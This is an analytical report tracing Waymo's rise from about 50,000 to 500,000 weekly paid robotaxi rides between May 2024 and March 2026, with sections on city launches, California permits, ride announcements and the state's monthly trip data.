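# Waymo's weekly paid rides from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026

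## Waymo's robotaxi service and where it stood in May 2024

Waymo is an American company that operates robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver on board. It began in January 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company under its present name in December 2016. It belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in May 2024, and 500,000 a week in ten US cities in March 2026. Explaining that tenfold rise requires defining what counts as a ride and when a city counts as open. It also requires knowing who could use the service in May 2024, when it was not available to everyone in two of the three markets.

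### Taking a ride

A passenger orders a Waymo with a phone app, much as they would an Uber. They enter a destination, see an estimated fare and request the car. The fare consists of a base fee plus charges for time and distance, according to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024). It also depends on demand and the availability of cars around the pickup and dropoff points, according to Waymo's *Trip pricing*. The passenger can adjust the pickup spot on a map but may have to walk a short way to reach it. Waymo tells riders that the car waits up to five minutes before leaving, and a passenger who misses it may owe a no-show fee. To start the trip, the passenger taps a button in the app to unlock the doors, gets in and presses Start Ride. If they forget to press it, a support agent calls into the car, according to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*.

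Waymo's automated driving system, which the company calls the Waymo Driver, then drives the car. It consists of cameras and other sensors on the car, and software that interprets their signals and steers, accelerates and brakes. In its *Fully autonomous FAQs*, Waymo warns new riders to expect more sudden braking than with a human driver.

Waymo's remote staff advise the car's software but do not drive the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), published that May, describes their work. For example, if an odd pattern of cones at a construction site could mean a lane shift or a closure, the software sends a question to a human agent. The agent sees live video from the car, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected. They might answer that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases the agent can request a particular lane, and in the hardest they can propose a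 path. The software keeps control of the car throughout, continues processing sensor data while it waits, and may take a different course from the one the agent proposed. If the car stops and cannot go on, a roadside crew comes to it, and Waymo promises passengers that a crew member will drive them the rest of the way.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, so Waymo can add cars without hiring a driver or an equivalent worker for each one.

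These descriptions come from Waymo, partly in answer to politicians who had doubts. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company, in a letter to Senator Ed Markey, conceded one ability close to remote driving. Some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, though Waymo said this had never happened outside training. The Office of Senator Markey, which questioned seven companies, still called the agents' role "little-understood" and said remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards in cars with no safety driver than in cars with one.

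### How Waymo opens a city

Human drivers first map a new city's streets in Waymo's cars. The software then drives with a trained specialist in the driver's seat until Waymo is satisfied with the results, and the specialist gets out. A Waymo spokesperson described this sequence in Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025). The first passengers in the driverless cars are usually Waymo's own employees. Austin was at this stage in the spring of 2024, when employees could ride across 43 square miles but the public could not (Waymo, 2024). Waymo then invites members of the public, mostly from a waitlist, and finally opens the service to anyone with the app. Driverless cars can be on the streets for months before anyone outside the company rides in one. In Miami they started in November 2025, and Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) promised rides for the following year.

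Fares do not line up neatly with these stages, because Waymo has carried invited riders both free and for money. The three markets of May 2024 each have several dates that somebody could call the launch:

| | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless rides for invited members of the public | 2019 | December 2022 | October 2023 |
| First paid driverless rides for the public | 2020 | August 2023 or soon after | 10 April 2024 |
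| Open to anyone with the app | 2020 | 25 June 2024 | November 2024 |

Waymo's launch in Los Angeles was the most complicated, with stages spread over thirteen months. In October 2023 the company began what it called a tour, offering free driverless rides to selected residents, who took more than 15,000 in five months. On 14 March 2024 it opened a permanent service, still free, to people from its waitlist. It began charging on 10 April (The Washington Times, 2024) and opened the service to everyone else in November (Waymo, 2024).

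The San Francisco entry for paid rides is vague because Waymo's statements don't make clear when it first charged a fare. In August 2023, Waymo (2023) announced its permit to charge for rides, called this the true beginning of commercial operations in the city, and said fares would start "in the coming weeks". The company later dated its commercial service there to August 2023, but it may have meant the permit rather than the first fare.

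From here on, a city's launch date is the date of its first paid driverless rides for members of the public, because earlier rides don't add to a count of paid rides. The date indicates little about the size of the service. On the first paid day in Los Angeles, customers shared 50 cars, and more than 50,000 people were on the waitlist. Waymo's own totals include a city as soon as the first invited riders get in. In *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), Waymo reported a total of 14 cities in September 2026, which included those three on the day the first invitations went out.

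### Who gives permission

In California, Waymo needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and on which roads driverless cars may run. It issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and deployment, which means regular public use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry the public in such cars and charge for it. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies may charge fares in deployment programs but not in pilot programs. To join either, a company must already hold the corresponding DMV permit.

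Waymo worked its way up this ladder slowly. It had authority to test with a safety driver from 2014 and without one from October 2018, according to the California DMV. The CPUC admitted it to the driverless pilot in San Francisco in November 2022 and allowed it to charge for driverless rides there in August 2023. So for the nearly nine months in between, the law kept those rides free. (Waymo did by then hold a permit to take fares with a safety driver on board, as the CPUC noted when it approved the pilot, which is why the launch date above has to specify driverless rides as well as paid ones.)

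The free month in Los Angeles looks more like Waymo's choice than a regulatory requirement. The Washington Times attributed it to a wait for final regulatory approval, but Insurance Journal's *Waymo's Robotaxi Expands into Los Angeles* (2024) reports that the CPUC approved the expansion two weeks before the March opening, and Waymo mentioned the approval the day before the opening.

City governments have had less say. Local officials objected when the state let Waymo charge in San Francisco, and the Los Angeles Department of Transportation worried about too little local oversight, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins charging for Los Angeles driverless taxi service, ending the freebies*. Neither stopped the service, but the DMV can stop all or part of it. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of the company's cars entered an active construction zone,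 according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). California's 2026 rules also make part of the usual launch sequence a legal requirement. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for deployment, and ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, Automotive Fleet reports.

Other states require less. Under Arizona's rules, summarized in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, a company files a plan for how police should deal with its cars. It also files a written statement acknowledging, among other things, that the cars can obey traffic law and will bring themselves to a safe condition if the driving system fails. A company that doesn't file these documents risks a cease-and-desist letter. Texas cities cannot regulate autonomous vehicles, according to the City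 of Austin. The state introduced its own authorization requirement, but the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced enforcement in June 2026, after the tenfold rise in Waymo's weekly paid rides.

### Rides, cars and miles

Weekly paid rides are the driverless trips that passengers completed and paid for in a week. Waymo announces the count as a round number. A trip with four passengers counts once, and a no-show does not count even if Waymo collects a fee for it.

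A service area is the part of a city where Waymo picks up and drops off passengers. In California, it can be smaller than the area where the DMV lets the cars drive, so a new permit does not by itself expand the service area.

The fleet is every car with Waymo's driving system. It can be larger than the number of cars carrying passengers on a given day, because some cars are in the workshop and others are being tested in cities without public riders yet.

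Rider-only miles are miles that the cars cover with no human driver. Despite the name, they include empty miles, which a car covers without a rider while it waits for a request, moves to another part of town or goes to a pickup. In June 2024 Waymo (2024) gave running totals of more than 20 million rider-only miles and nearly 2 million paid driverless trips for the public. That comes to slightly more than 10 miles per paid trip, but the average trip must have been shorter, because the 20 million also includes empty miles, free rides, employee rides and tests. How much shorter cannot be calculated from these two totals.

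### The three markets in May 2024

Phoenix was Waymo's oldest market and the only one open to everybody. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public there since 2020, at first across roughly 50 square miles. The service area grew to 180 square miles by May 2023 and to over 225 by the end of that year, about ten times the size of Manhattan, according to Waymo (2023). People in Phoenix could also book a Waymo through the Uber app.

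In San Francisco the service area covered the whole mainland city, but riders needed an invitation until 25 June. By then, nearly 300,000 people had joined the waitlist. Los Angeles had been a paid market for only a few weeks. Its service area covered 63 square miles, from Santa Monica to downtown, the cars stayed off the freeways, and Waymo was admitting riders gradually there too. The figure of 50,000 therefore understates demand in the two California cities, though it is hard to say by how much, since signing up is free and not everyone on a waitlist becomes a regular customer.

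The car in all three was the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV that Waymo limits to four riders.

Waymo's ridership was also growing fast before May 2024, though the early figures are not quite comparable with the later ones. In March 2022 Waymo was giving hundreds of rides a week in Phoenix (*Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, 2022). In May 2023 it reported giving the public over 10,000 rides a week in Phoenix and San Francisco, and said it intended to reach ten times that scale by the following summer (Waymo, 2023). It again reported "over 10,000" in August 2023. Both figures include San Francisco rides, which were still free, so paid rides grew by more than the fivefold increase that the announcements suggest between August 2023 and May 2024.

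Much of the increase probably came soon after August. Waymo reported more than 700,000 trips for 2023 through the end of November, an average of a little under 15,000 a week. If it gave exactly 10,000 a week until the August announcement, it would have given about 24,000 a week over the next sixteen weeks. Because the announced figure was "over 10,000", the autumn rate may well have been lower than 24,000, but it was very likely higher than the summer rate.

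During that autumn Waymo also lost its main rival. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022, and the CPUC had expanded its permission to charge for rides on the same day it approved Waymo's. Cruise then took its cars off the streets after its handling of an accident in late 2023 (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*). It resumed autonomous driving in some markets in May 2024, with safety drivers. Some of its customers presumably turned to Waymo, but in San Francisco they would have had to join the waitlist first.

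## The record of weekly paid rides from 50,000 to 500,000

The company or its parent announces a figure for Waymo's weekly paid rides only from time to time, so the record consists of a handful of figures.

Several of these figures first appeared on social media. Waymo announced more than 50,000 paid trips a week in an X post on 9 May 2024, reproduced by CleanTechnica (2024). Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, announced 100,000 on LinkedIn that August, according to NBC Connecticut. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, announced 200,000 in an X post quoted by EVMagz (2025). Waymo also used X to announce 500,000, which is about 50 rides a minute, as Oh (2026) notes in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

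Other figures come from Pichai's remarks to investors when Alphabet reports its quarterly results. Pichai (2024) reported 150,000 weekly paid rides in October, and Pichai (2025) reported 250,000 the following April, which he said was five times the level a year earlier.

Around the turn of 2026, the higher of two figures was published first. CNBC's *Waymo crosses 450,000 weekly paid rides as Alphabet robotaxi unit widens lead* (2025) took the 450,000 figure from a letter by Tiger Global, an investment firm with a large stake in Waymo. Tiger had estimated it from public data, and Waymo declined to comment. Waymo then gave the same figure in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), in which it asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan. About a week later, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced a $16 billion investment round, gave the lower figure of more than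 400,000. Pichai (2026) also used the lower figure in *Q4 earnings call*.

| Date | Weekly rides | Who stated it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2024 | more than 50,000 | Waymo, on X (quoted by CleanTechnica) |
| 20 August 2024 | more than 100,000 | Tekedra Mawakana, on LinkedIn (reported by NBC Connecticut) |
| 29 October 2024 | over 150,000 | Pichai, on Alphabet's earnings call |
| 27 February 2025 | over 200,000 | Pichai, on X (quoted by EVMagz) |
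| 24 April 2025 | over 250,000 | Pichai, on Alphabet's earnings call |
| 8 December 2025 | over 450,000 (an estimate) | Tiger Global, in a letter seen by CNBC |
| 28 January 2026 | more than 450,000 | Waymo, in a letter to the CPUC |
| Early February 2026 | more than 400,000 | Waymo, announcing its investment round, and Pichai, on Alphabet's earnings call |
| 26 March 2026 | 500,000 | Waymo, on X (reported by Oh) |

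### How fast the rides grew

The first and last announcements are 686 days apart, or about 22 and a half months. A tenfold rise is 3.32 doublings, so weekly paid rides doubled every 207 days on average, a little under seven months. That is growth of about 11% a month.

The growth rate fell over the period. Weekly paid rides took 103 days to double from 50,000 to 100,000, 191 days to double from 100,000 to 200,000, and 336 days to double from 250,000 to 500,000. These are monthly growth rates of about 23%, 12% and 6.5%.

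In absolute numbers, growth did not slow. Waymo's weekly total rose by 200,000 rides in the 50 weeks to 24 April 2025, an average increase of 4,000 each week, and by 250,000 in the next 48 weeks, or about 5,200 each week. A straight line therefore describes the rise better than a constant percentage does. The table below compares the two. Both curves are set to start at 50,000 and end at 500,000, so only the dates in between test them.

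| Date | Announced | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | 100,000 | 118,000 | 71,000 |
| 29 October 2024 | 150,000 | 163,000 | 89,000 |
| 27 February 2025 | 200,000 | 243,000 | 134,000 |
| 24 April 2025 | 250,000 | 280,000 | 162,000 |
| 28 January 2026 | 450,000 | 463,000 | 413,000 |

The straight line is off by at most 43,000 weekly rides, and the percentage curve by at most 88,000. Every announced figure lies somewhat below the line. This may be partly because the announcements give minimums ("more than"), and it is partly because the pace picked up a little after April 2025.

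Shorter stretches of the record are much less informative. The announcements imply that weekly rides grew by about 2,900 each week between October 2024 and February 2025, and by 6,250 each week between February and April 2025. Growth is unlikely to have more than doubled. Pichai probably announced the 200,000 figure some time after Waymo had passed it.

The record also does not show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down as Waymo approached 500,000. If Tiger Global was right and the weekly count had reached 450,000 by 8 December, it rose by about 6,100 a week from April until then and by 3,200 a week afterwards. If Waymo reached 450,000 in late January, when it gave the figure to the CPUC, the count rose by 5,000 a week before that and by 6,100 a week afterwards.

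A nearly straight line is a little surprising for a popular new service. If growth had come from satisfied riders recruiting others, rides would more likely have grown by a steady percentage, at least early on. Adding a roughly constant number of rides looks more like the result of Waymo putting cars on the road at a steady pace, but the announcements alone aren't enough to establish that.

### What an announced figure means

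Each date in the record is the day someone announced the number, and Waymo may have reached it weeks earlier. The 150,000 figure is the clearest example. Pichai gave it in October 2024, and Waymo (2024) repeated "over 150,000" in its review of the year in December. On 4 February 2025, Pichai (2025) told investors that Waymo was "averaging over 150,000 trips each week, and growing". Twenty-three days later he announced 200,000. Rides can hardly have risen by a third in that time, so the February figure was either out of date or an average over the preceding months.

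Waymo may have reported the starting figure late as well. If rides in April 2025 were five times those of a year earlier, as Pichai said, Waymo was already giving about 50,000 a week in late April 2024, two weeks before its post on X. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held on 23 July, Pichai put the count at "well over 50,000", four weeks before Mawakana announced 100,000. An error of a few weeks could mean the first doubling took 80 or 130 days instead of 103, but it makes little difference to the comparison with the last doubling, which took more than three times as long.

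Waymo's practice of reporting minimums probably also explains why the 450,000 figure came before the 400,000 one. "More than 400,000" is still true of a service that gives 450,000 rides a week, and Waymo leaves old minimums in its documents. In the same letter to the CPUC, it reported over 1 million rides a month, a level it had first reached the previous spring, although 450,000 a week would be nearly 2 million a month. A less innocent possibility is that 450,000 was a good week and 400,000 was closer to an ordinary one. Waymo did not explain the difference. The letter to the CPUC is better evidence than the February statements, because Waymo wrote it to its regulator and specified trips by "paying members of the public", while the February statements mention only rides.

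The wording differs again for the 500,000 milestone. Waymo's X post in March 2026 reported paid rides, but a month later Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, described them as "fully autonomous rides". Free rides for invited passengers in a new city would count under Pichai's description but not under Waymo's. Such rides were presumably few compared with half a million, but they can't be subtracted because the announcements don't give their number.

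The announcements also don't divide the total by city. The closest thing to a breakdown is a pair of statements from 2024. In July, Pichai said the rides were "primarily in San Francisco and Phoenix", and in August a Waymo spokesperson said San Francisco had the most, according to NBC Connecticut. The CPUC's trip data fill some of this gap for California.

### Which ten cities

When Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides, it was operating in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that the last four had opened the month before. Miami had opened in January. Half of the ten cities had therefore been open for about nine weeks or less, and some of their rides may still have been free.

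These "cities" are really metropolitan areas. San Jose is missing from the list, even though Waymo had been charging for rides in Silicon Valley since early 2025. Pichai also counted the San Francisco Bay Area as one city in April 2026, when he gave a total of 11 after the Nashville launch, six of them new that year. The new ones were Nashville, Miami and the four that opened in February, and the other five were Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the Bay Area. Counting San Jose separately would have made the total 12. Waymo was more precise in February 2026, when it referred to six "major U.S. metropolitan areas".

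The increase from three cities to ten doesn't count what Waymo added within the original three. For example, extending the Bay Area service from San Francisco down the peninsula reached many potential riders without adding a city to the count.

Press counts do not always match Waymo's. NBC Connecticut counted Austin among the commercial cities in August 2024, although Mathews noted that the service there was still only for employees.

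### Checking the figures against yearly totals

Waymo also reports its annual ride totals, which one good week can barely affect. In December 2024, it reported over 4 million rides for the year and over 5 million since the service began. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) gives 15 million rides for 2025 and a lifetime total above 20 million. The totals are at least consistent with each other, since 5 million plus 15 million is 20 million.

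The reported total of "over 4 million" rides in 2024 also provides a check on the weekly figures. If weekly rides rose in a straight line from each announcement to the next, they add up to 3.8 million between 9 May and the end of the year. The months before May require a guess, because Waymo's last announcement before then was "over 10,000" a week in August 2023. If rides rose from 20,000 a week in January to 50,000 in May, those months add about 0.6 million. That brings the estimate for the year to about 4.5 million, which is consistent with the reported total.

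The fit would be worse if Waymo had announced exceptional weeks. If every announced figure were 20% above the ordinary level at the time, the estimate would drop to 3.7 million and Waymo could not have reached 4 million.

The same method for 2025 looks like this:

| Part of 2025 | Assumed weekly rides | Rides in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 February | 176,000 rising to 200,000 | 1.5 million |
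| 27 February to 24 April | 200,000 rising to 250,000 | 1.8 million |
| 24 April to 31 December | 250,000 rising to 437,000 | 12.3 million |
| Whole year | | 15.6 million |

The end-of-year value of 437,000 is a linear interpolation between the April 2025 and March 2026 figures. The estimate is 4% higher than Waymo's total of 15 million. Rounding could account for most of the difference, or rides may have grown slowly in the summer and faster in the autumn. In either case, the announced weekly figures must have been close to typical.

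Tiger Global's estimate fits Waymo's 2025 total less well. If weekly rides rose in a straight line from 250,000 in April to 450,000 on 8 December, the year's total would be 16.2 million, 8% more than Waymo reported. The estimate could still be right if growth was concentrated late in that period, but a straight-line rise that reached 450,000 in January comes closer to Waymo's total.

Lifetime totals provide a rougher check on shorter periods. Waymo reached 10 million trips in May 2025, twice its total of five months earlier, and Mawakana said that all of them were paid, according to Finviz (2025). Five million trips in five months is about 230,000 a week, which is plausible for a period when the announced minimums rose from 150,000 to 250,000. The average is toward the upper end of that range, as expected if the true numbers were above the minimums. Pichai reported that the lifetime total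 passed 20 million in December 2025. The second 10 million took about seven months, averaging roughly 330,000 a week, which fits a rise from 250,000 in April to above 400,000 by the end of the year.

Shorter rides don't appear to explain the increase. According to Waymo's yearly reviews, riders spent over 1 million hours in the cars on the 4 million rides of 2024, or about 15 minutes per ride. They spent over 3.8 million hours on the first 14 million rides of 2025, or about 16 minutes per ride.

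## How much of the rise came from California

California accounted for about three fifths of the tenfold rise in Waymo's weekly paid rides. The California data are more reliable than the national figures because Waymo must give the CPUC an exact count of its trips in the state for each month.

### What Waymo reports to the state

The CPUC collects quarterly data from every company in its driverless programs and asks for more from those that may charge fares. In a proposed decision on the paid programs, the CPUC listed data including the pickup and dropoff locations of trips, the number of accessible rides, service to disadvantaged communities and miles driven. Companies must split the miles into those driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger on board.

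CPUC staff post the reports online as spreadsheets. If a company considers some of the data confidential, it also submits a public version with "REDACTED" in the cells it wants to withhold, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The CPUC then reviews the confidentiality claim. In April 2024 it was still reviewing claims Waymo had made for reports from 2022.

Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyzed the reports from August 2023 to December 2025 and described the public versions as highly redacted. The monthly statewide totals of trips, passengers and miles remain public. Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo withholds the number of trips in each census tract (a small area used for population statistics). The public reports therefore don't show how California's rides divide between San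 Francisco and Los Angeles. When Waymo volunteered some figures on stopped cars in 2026, it added that it was not giving up confidentiality for such data in its quarterly reports.

The statewide totals have included only Waymo since late 2023. Cruise also reported trips until it suspended its service that October, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2026).

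A few of these trips are free, though people often call them all "paid". Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, which compiles the reports, shows that between 95.5% and 96.1% of trips had a fare in each quarter of 2025. Some of the free trips may be by guests of Waymo employees. The CPUC notes that Waymo mistakenly left these guest trips out of its early 2022 reports and later added them.

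### The monthly counts

The table shows Waymo's California trips as compiled by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks the filings. Months differ in length, so the table also gives a weekly average, which is the month's trips divided by its number of days, times seven. In May 2024, Waymo's 143,621 trips averaged about 32,400 a week.

| Month | 2024: trips | 2024: per week | 2025: trips | 2025: per week | 2026: trips | 2026: per week |
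|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 77,242 | 17,400 | 550,457 | 124,300 | 1,322,995 | 298,700 |
| February | 74,233 | 17,900 | 559,569 | 139,900 | 1,220,485 | 305,100 |
| March | 83,851 | 18,900 | 708,180 | 159,900 | 1,363,071 | 307,800 |
| April | 92,002 | 21,500 | 776,058 | 181,100 | | |
| May | 143,621 | 32,400 | 875,592 | 197,700 | | |
| June | 188,847 | 44,100 | 583,262 | 136,100 | | |
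| July | 250,752 | 56,600 | 778,812 | 175,900 | | |
| August | 312,245 | 70,500 | 880,643 | 198,900 | | |
| September | 354,124 | 82,600 | 1,016,546 | 237,200 | | |
| October | 453,478 | 102,400 | 1,217,872 | 275,000 | | |
| November | 503,634 | 117,500 | 1,273,473 | 297,100 | | |
| December | 541,378 | 122,200 | 1,257,187 | 283,900 | | |

Other compilations match these numbers. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* has the same counts through March 2025 and also covers the paid program's first four months, August to November 2023. Adding those months to Platform Aeronaut's counts through December 2025 gives 13,790,147 trips, the same total that Abdelhalim reports.

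Platform Aeronaut marks the 2026 counts as minimums because Waymo redacted the number of trips in at least one other filing. The missing trips are probably from the pilot program, which Waymo reported separately in early 2026. Pilot rides are free, so leaving them out should not affect a count of paid rides.

September 2025 was the first month with more than a million trips. Uber and Lyft together provide roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to Donnelly, about 25 times as many.

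The trips also became longer, from an average of 2.8 miles with a passenger on board in May 2024 to 3.9 miles in March 2026. As a result, the distance Waymo carried passengers in California increased 13-fold, while the number of trips increased 9.5-fold. Abdelhalim attributes the longer trips since mid-2025 to Waymo's expansion into less dense suburbs and its use of freeways.

### California's share of the rise

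California accounted for about 61% of the increase in Waymo's weekly rides between May 2024 and March 2026. Rides in the state rose from about 32,400 a week to 307,800, an increase of 275,400, while the announced national figure rose from 50,000 to 500,000, an increase of 450,000. The remaining 39%, or about 174,600 weekly rides, came from Phoenix and the cities that Waymo added in other states.

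The national figures are rounded, and the California figures include some free rides. The next table shows how much the result changes when each input is varied separately.

| Assumption | California's share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Figures as announced and reported | 61% |
| The national count in May 2024 was really 60,000 | 63% |
| The national count in March 2026 was really 520,000 | 59% |
| The national count averaged only 480,000 over March 2026 | 64% |
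| 4% of California rides in May 2024 and 4.5% in March 2026 were free | 58% |

The 480,000 case is plausible because Waymo announced its milestone on 26 March. If it had only just reached 500,000 rides a week, its average for the whole month was lower, and the California figure is a monthly average. The starting figures matter less because both are small compared with the increase. California's share would reach two thirds only if its April 2026 count of 330,400 rides a week replaced the March one, but that would compare California in April with the whole country in March.

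California accounted for most of the rise mainly because it already had most of the rides. Its share of Waymo's rides was about 65% in May 2024 and about 62% in March 2026. Rides in the rest of the country grew slightly faster, from about 17,600 to 192,200 a week, or 11-fold.

California accounted for a much larger share of the rise in the first half of the period than in the second. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the state added about 148,600 weekly rides, 74% of the national increase of 200,000. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it added about 126,700, 51% of the national increase of 250,000. Rounding could shift both percentages by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

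Annual totals provide a check that doesn't depend on the weekly announcements. Waymo reported 15 million rides nationally for 2025, and its California filings for that year add up to 10.5 million trips, or 70% of the national total. That is between California's shares of weekly rides in April 2025 (72%) and January 2026 (66%).

### Permits and openings

Each time the DMV approved a larger driving area, the CPUC had to approve an updated passenger safety plan before Waymo could charge for rides there. Most of the dates below come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025).

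| New area for paid driverless rides | Waymo's request to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 days |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 days |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 days |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 days |

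The 2024 request met more resistance than the 2025 one. In February 2024 the CPUC put off its decision while San Mateo County was raising concerns about the cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Mateo County is the latest community expressing concern against Waymo* (2024). CPUC staff approved the request in March, and the commissioners upheld the approval on 20 June after opponents asked them to review it. Nobody protested against the 2025 request, and 23 organizations and individuals, including the mayor of San José, wrote in support.

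Waymo needed these approvals to grow in the new areas, but it decided when to start service and how many cars to send. It is therefore worth checking whether rides jumped after each opening.

Los Angeles passes this test fairly well. Waymo began charging there on 10 April 2024, and California's weekly trips rose by 51% from April to May, the fastest monthly growth from January 2024 to March 2026. San Francisco could also have contributed, and the redactions make it impossible to separate the two cities' trips.

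The end of San Francisco's waitlist fits the timing of the growth less well. Waymo opened the service there to everyone on 25 June 2024, after the steepest growth. Growth increased only a little afterwards, with weekly trips rising by 11,600 in June, 12,600 in July and 13,900 in August. Abdelhalim nevertheless links the rapid growth of mid-2024 to both the end of the waitlist and the expansion into Los Angeles.

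In Los Angeles, growth slowed after Waymo opened the service to everyone in November 2024. California's weekly trips rose by 19,800 in October, 15,100 in November, 4,700 in December and 2,100 in January. In both cities, Waymo may have been letting people off the waitlist as fast as it had cars for them, in which case ending the waitlist would have added potential customers but few rides.

The slowdown that winter was shorter than it looks in the monthly totals. Cohen (2025) reported in *It's Waymo's world. We're all just riding in it* that California rides rose by roughly 2% in both January and February 2025 and then by 27% in March. Cohen wrote that growth had never before slowed for several months and then sped up dramatically. Much of this pattern arises because February is three days shorter than January and March. On a weekly basis, trips rose by 2% in January, 13% in February and 14%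 in March. The lull was in December and January. Trips also dipped in December 2025, and although two winters are not much evidence, the holidays may be partly responsible.

The effect of the CPUC's May 2025 approval, which allowed paid rides in San José, is also hard to see. Waymo had started charging in part of Silicon Valley earlier that year. California's weekly trips rose by 20,000 in March, 21,200 in April and 16,600 in May, mostly before the approval. The first full month after it was June, when protests disrupted the service.

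Airport access came too late to explain much of the rise. Waymo began serving San José's airport in November 2025 and San Francisco's in January 2026, at first for selected riders. California's weekly count rose by less than 4% between November and March. Airport trips may have replaced shorter trips or kept the total from falling, but the public totals do not separate them from other trips.

### The June 2025 protests

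In June 2025 people in Los Angeles and San Francisco protested against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Some people vandalized Waymo's cars, and the company temporarily suspended operations, according to Donnelly. Abdelhalim mentions a suspension only in Los Angeles. California's weekly trips fell 31%, from 197,700 in May to 136,100 in June.

The cause of this drop is much clearer than the cause of any of the jumps, because Waymo stopped offering rides in a large market and the number of rides fell in the same month. Weekly trips didn't return to their May level until August, and Matthew Raifman found, in an analysis Hubbard cites, that the protests depressed ridership until September. The slow recovery is harder to explain, because the totals don't show whether Waymo kept cars off the streets during those months or riders stayed away.

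If weekly trips had risen in a straight line from May to September, Waymo would have given roughly 600,000 more rides: about 300,000 in June, 180,000 in July and 130,000 in August. That shortfall would explain why assuming steady growth between the national announcements gives 15.6 million rides for 2025, while Waymo reported 15 million. The close match is partly luck, since both estimates are crude.

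The disruption delayed California's growth but apparently did not reduce it for long. Weekly trips rose by 38,300 in September, 37,800 in October and 22,100 in November, together more than a third of California's increase between May 2024 and March 2026. Much of this autumn rise looks like catching up, because the average gain over the six months from May to November was about 16,600 a month, only slightly below the 18,400 a month in the four months before the protests.

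### Growth in existing markets

Cohen argued in June 2025 that Waymo had grown not only by expanding into new markets but also because people in existing ones had come to embrace the cars. The California data support at least the claim that new markets don't explain all the growth. Waymo was already charging for rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles in May 2024, and California supplied 74% of the national increase over the next eleven months.

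But Waymo also expanded its existing markets, so some of the California growth came from places such as San José, where it offered no paid rides in May 2024.

Autumn 2025 provides better evidence of growth within an established area. Waymo's reports covered 1,796 census tracts in both the third and fourth quarters, according to Robotaxi Tracker. Trips rose by 40% from one quarter to the next. Expansion may still have contributed, because the tracts show the area Waymo reports on, and Waymo may have opened parts of that area to riders only during the autumn.

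The trip counts also cannot confirm that people "embraced" the cars, if that means demand drove the growth. Rides would have risen the same way if demand had exceeded supply all along and Waymo had added cars.

### The flattening in early 2026

Growth in California had slowed sharply by the spring of 2026, as Harry Campbell pointed out in a May analysis for The Driverless Digest, a robotaxi newsletter. Weekly trips rose by 14,800 in January but by only 2,700 in March, and Campbell concluded that California might be nearing a plateau, according to Ride AI's *Doctors for AVs*. Raifman agreed that growth was slowing but said weak demand was not the whole explanation.

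The CPUC counts match Campbell's figures, but January is a poor starting point because most of that month's gain was a rebound from a drop of 13,300 weekly trips in December. Growth had stalled earlier, with weekly trips rising by only 10,600, or less than 4%, between November 2025 and March 2026. They had risen by 42,400, or 36%, during the same months a year earlier, so the season alone cannot explain the stall.

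Redacted pilot trips are also unlikely to hide much growth. Waymo's pilot report for the first quarter of 2026 has about 67,000 rows of data, compared with 9.6 million in its deployment report. Rows do not correspond exactly to trips, but the deployment report has about 140 times as many rows.

Waymo's wait for permission to expand may seem a better explanation. The CPUC (2026) did not approve Waymo's January request until August. In July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported that the delay was slowing Waymo's expansion and preventing it from charging California passengers for rides in its new van, the Ojai.

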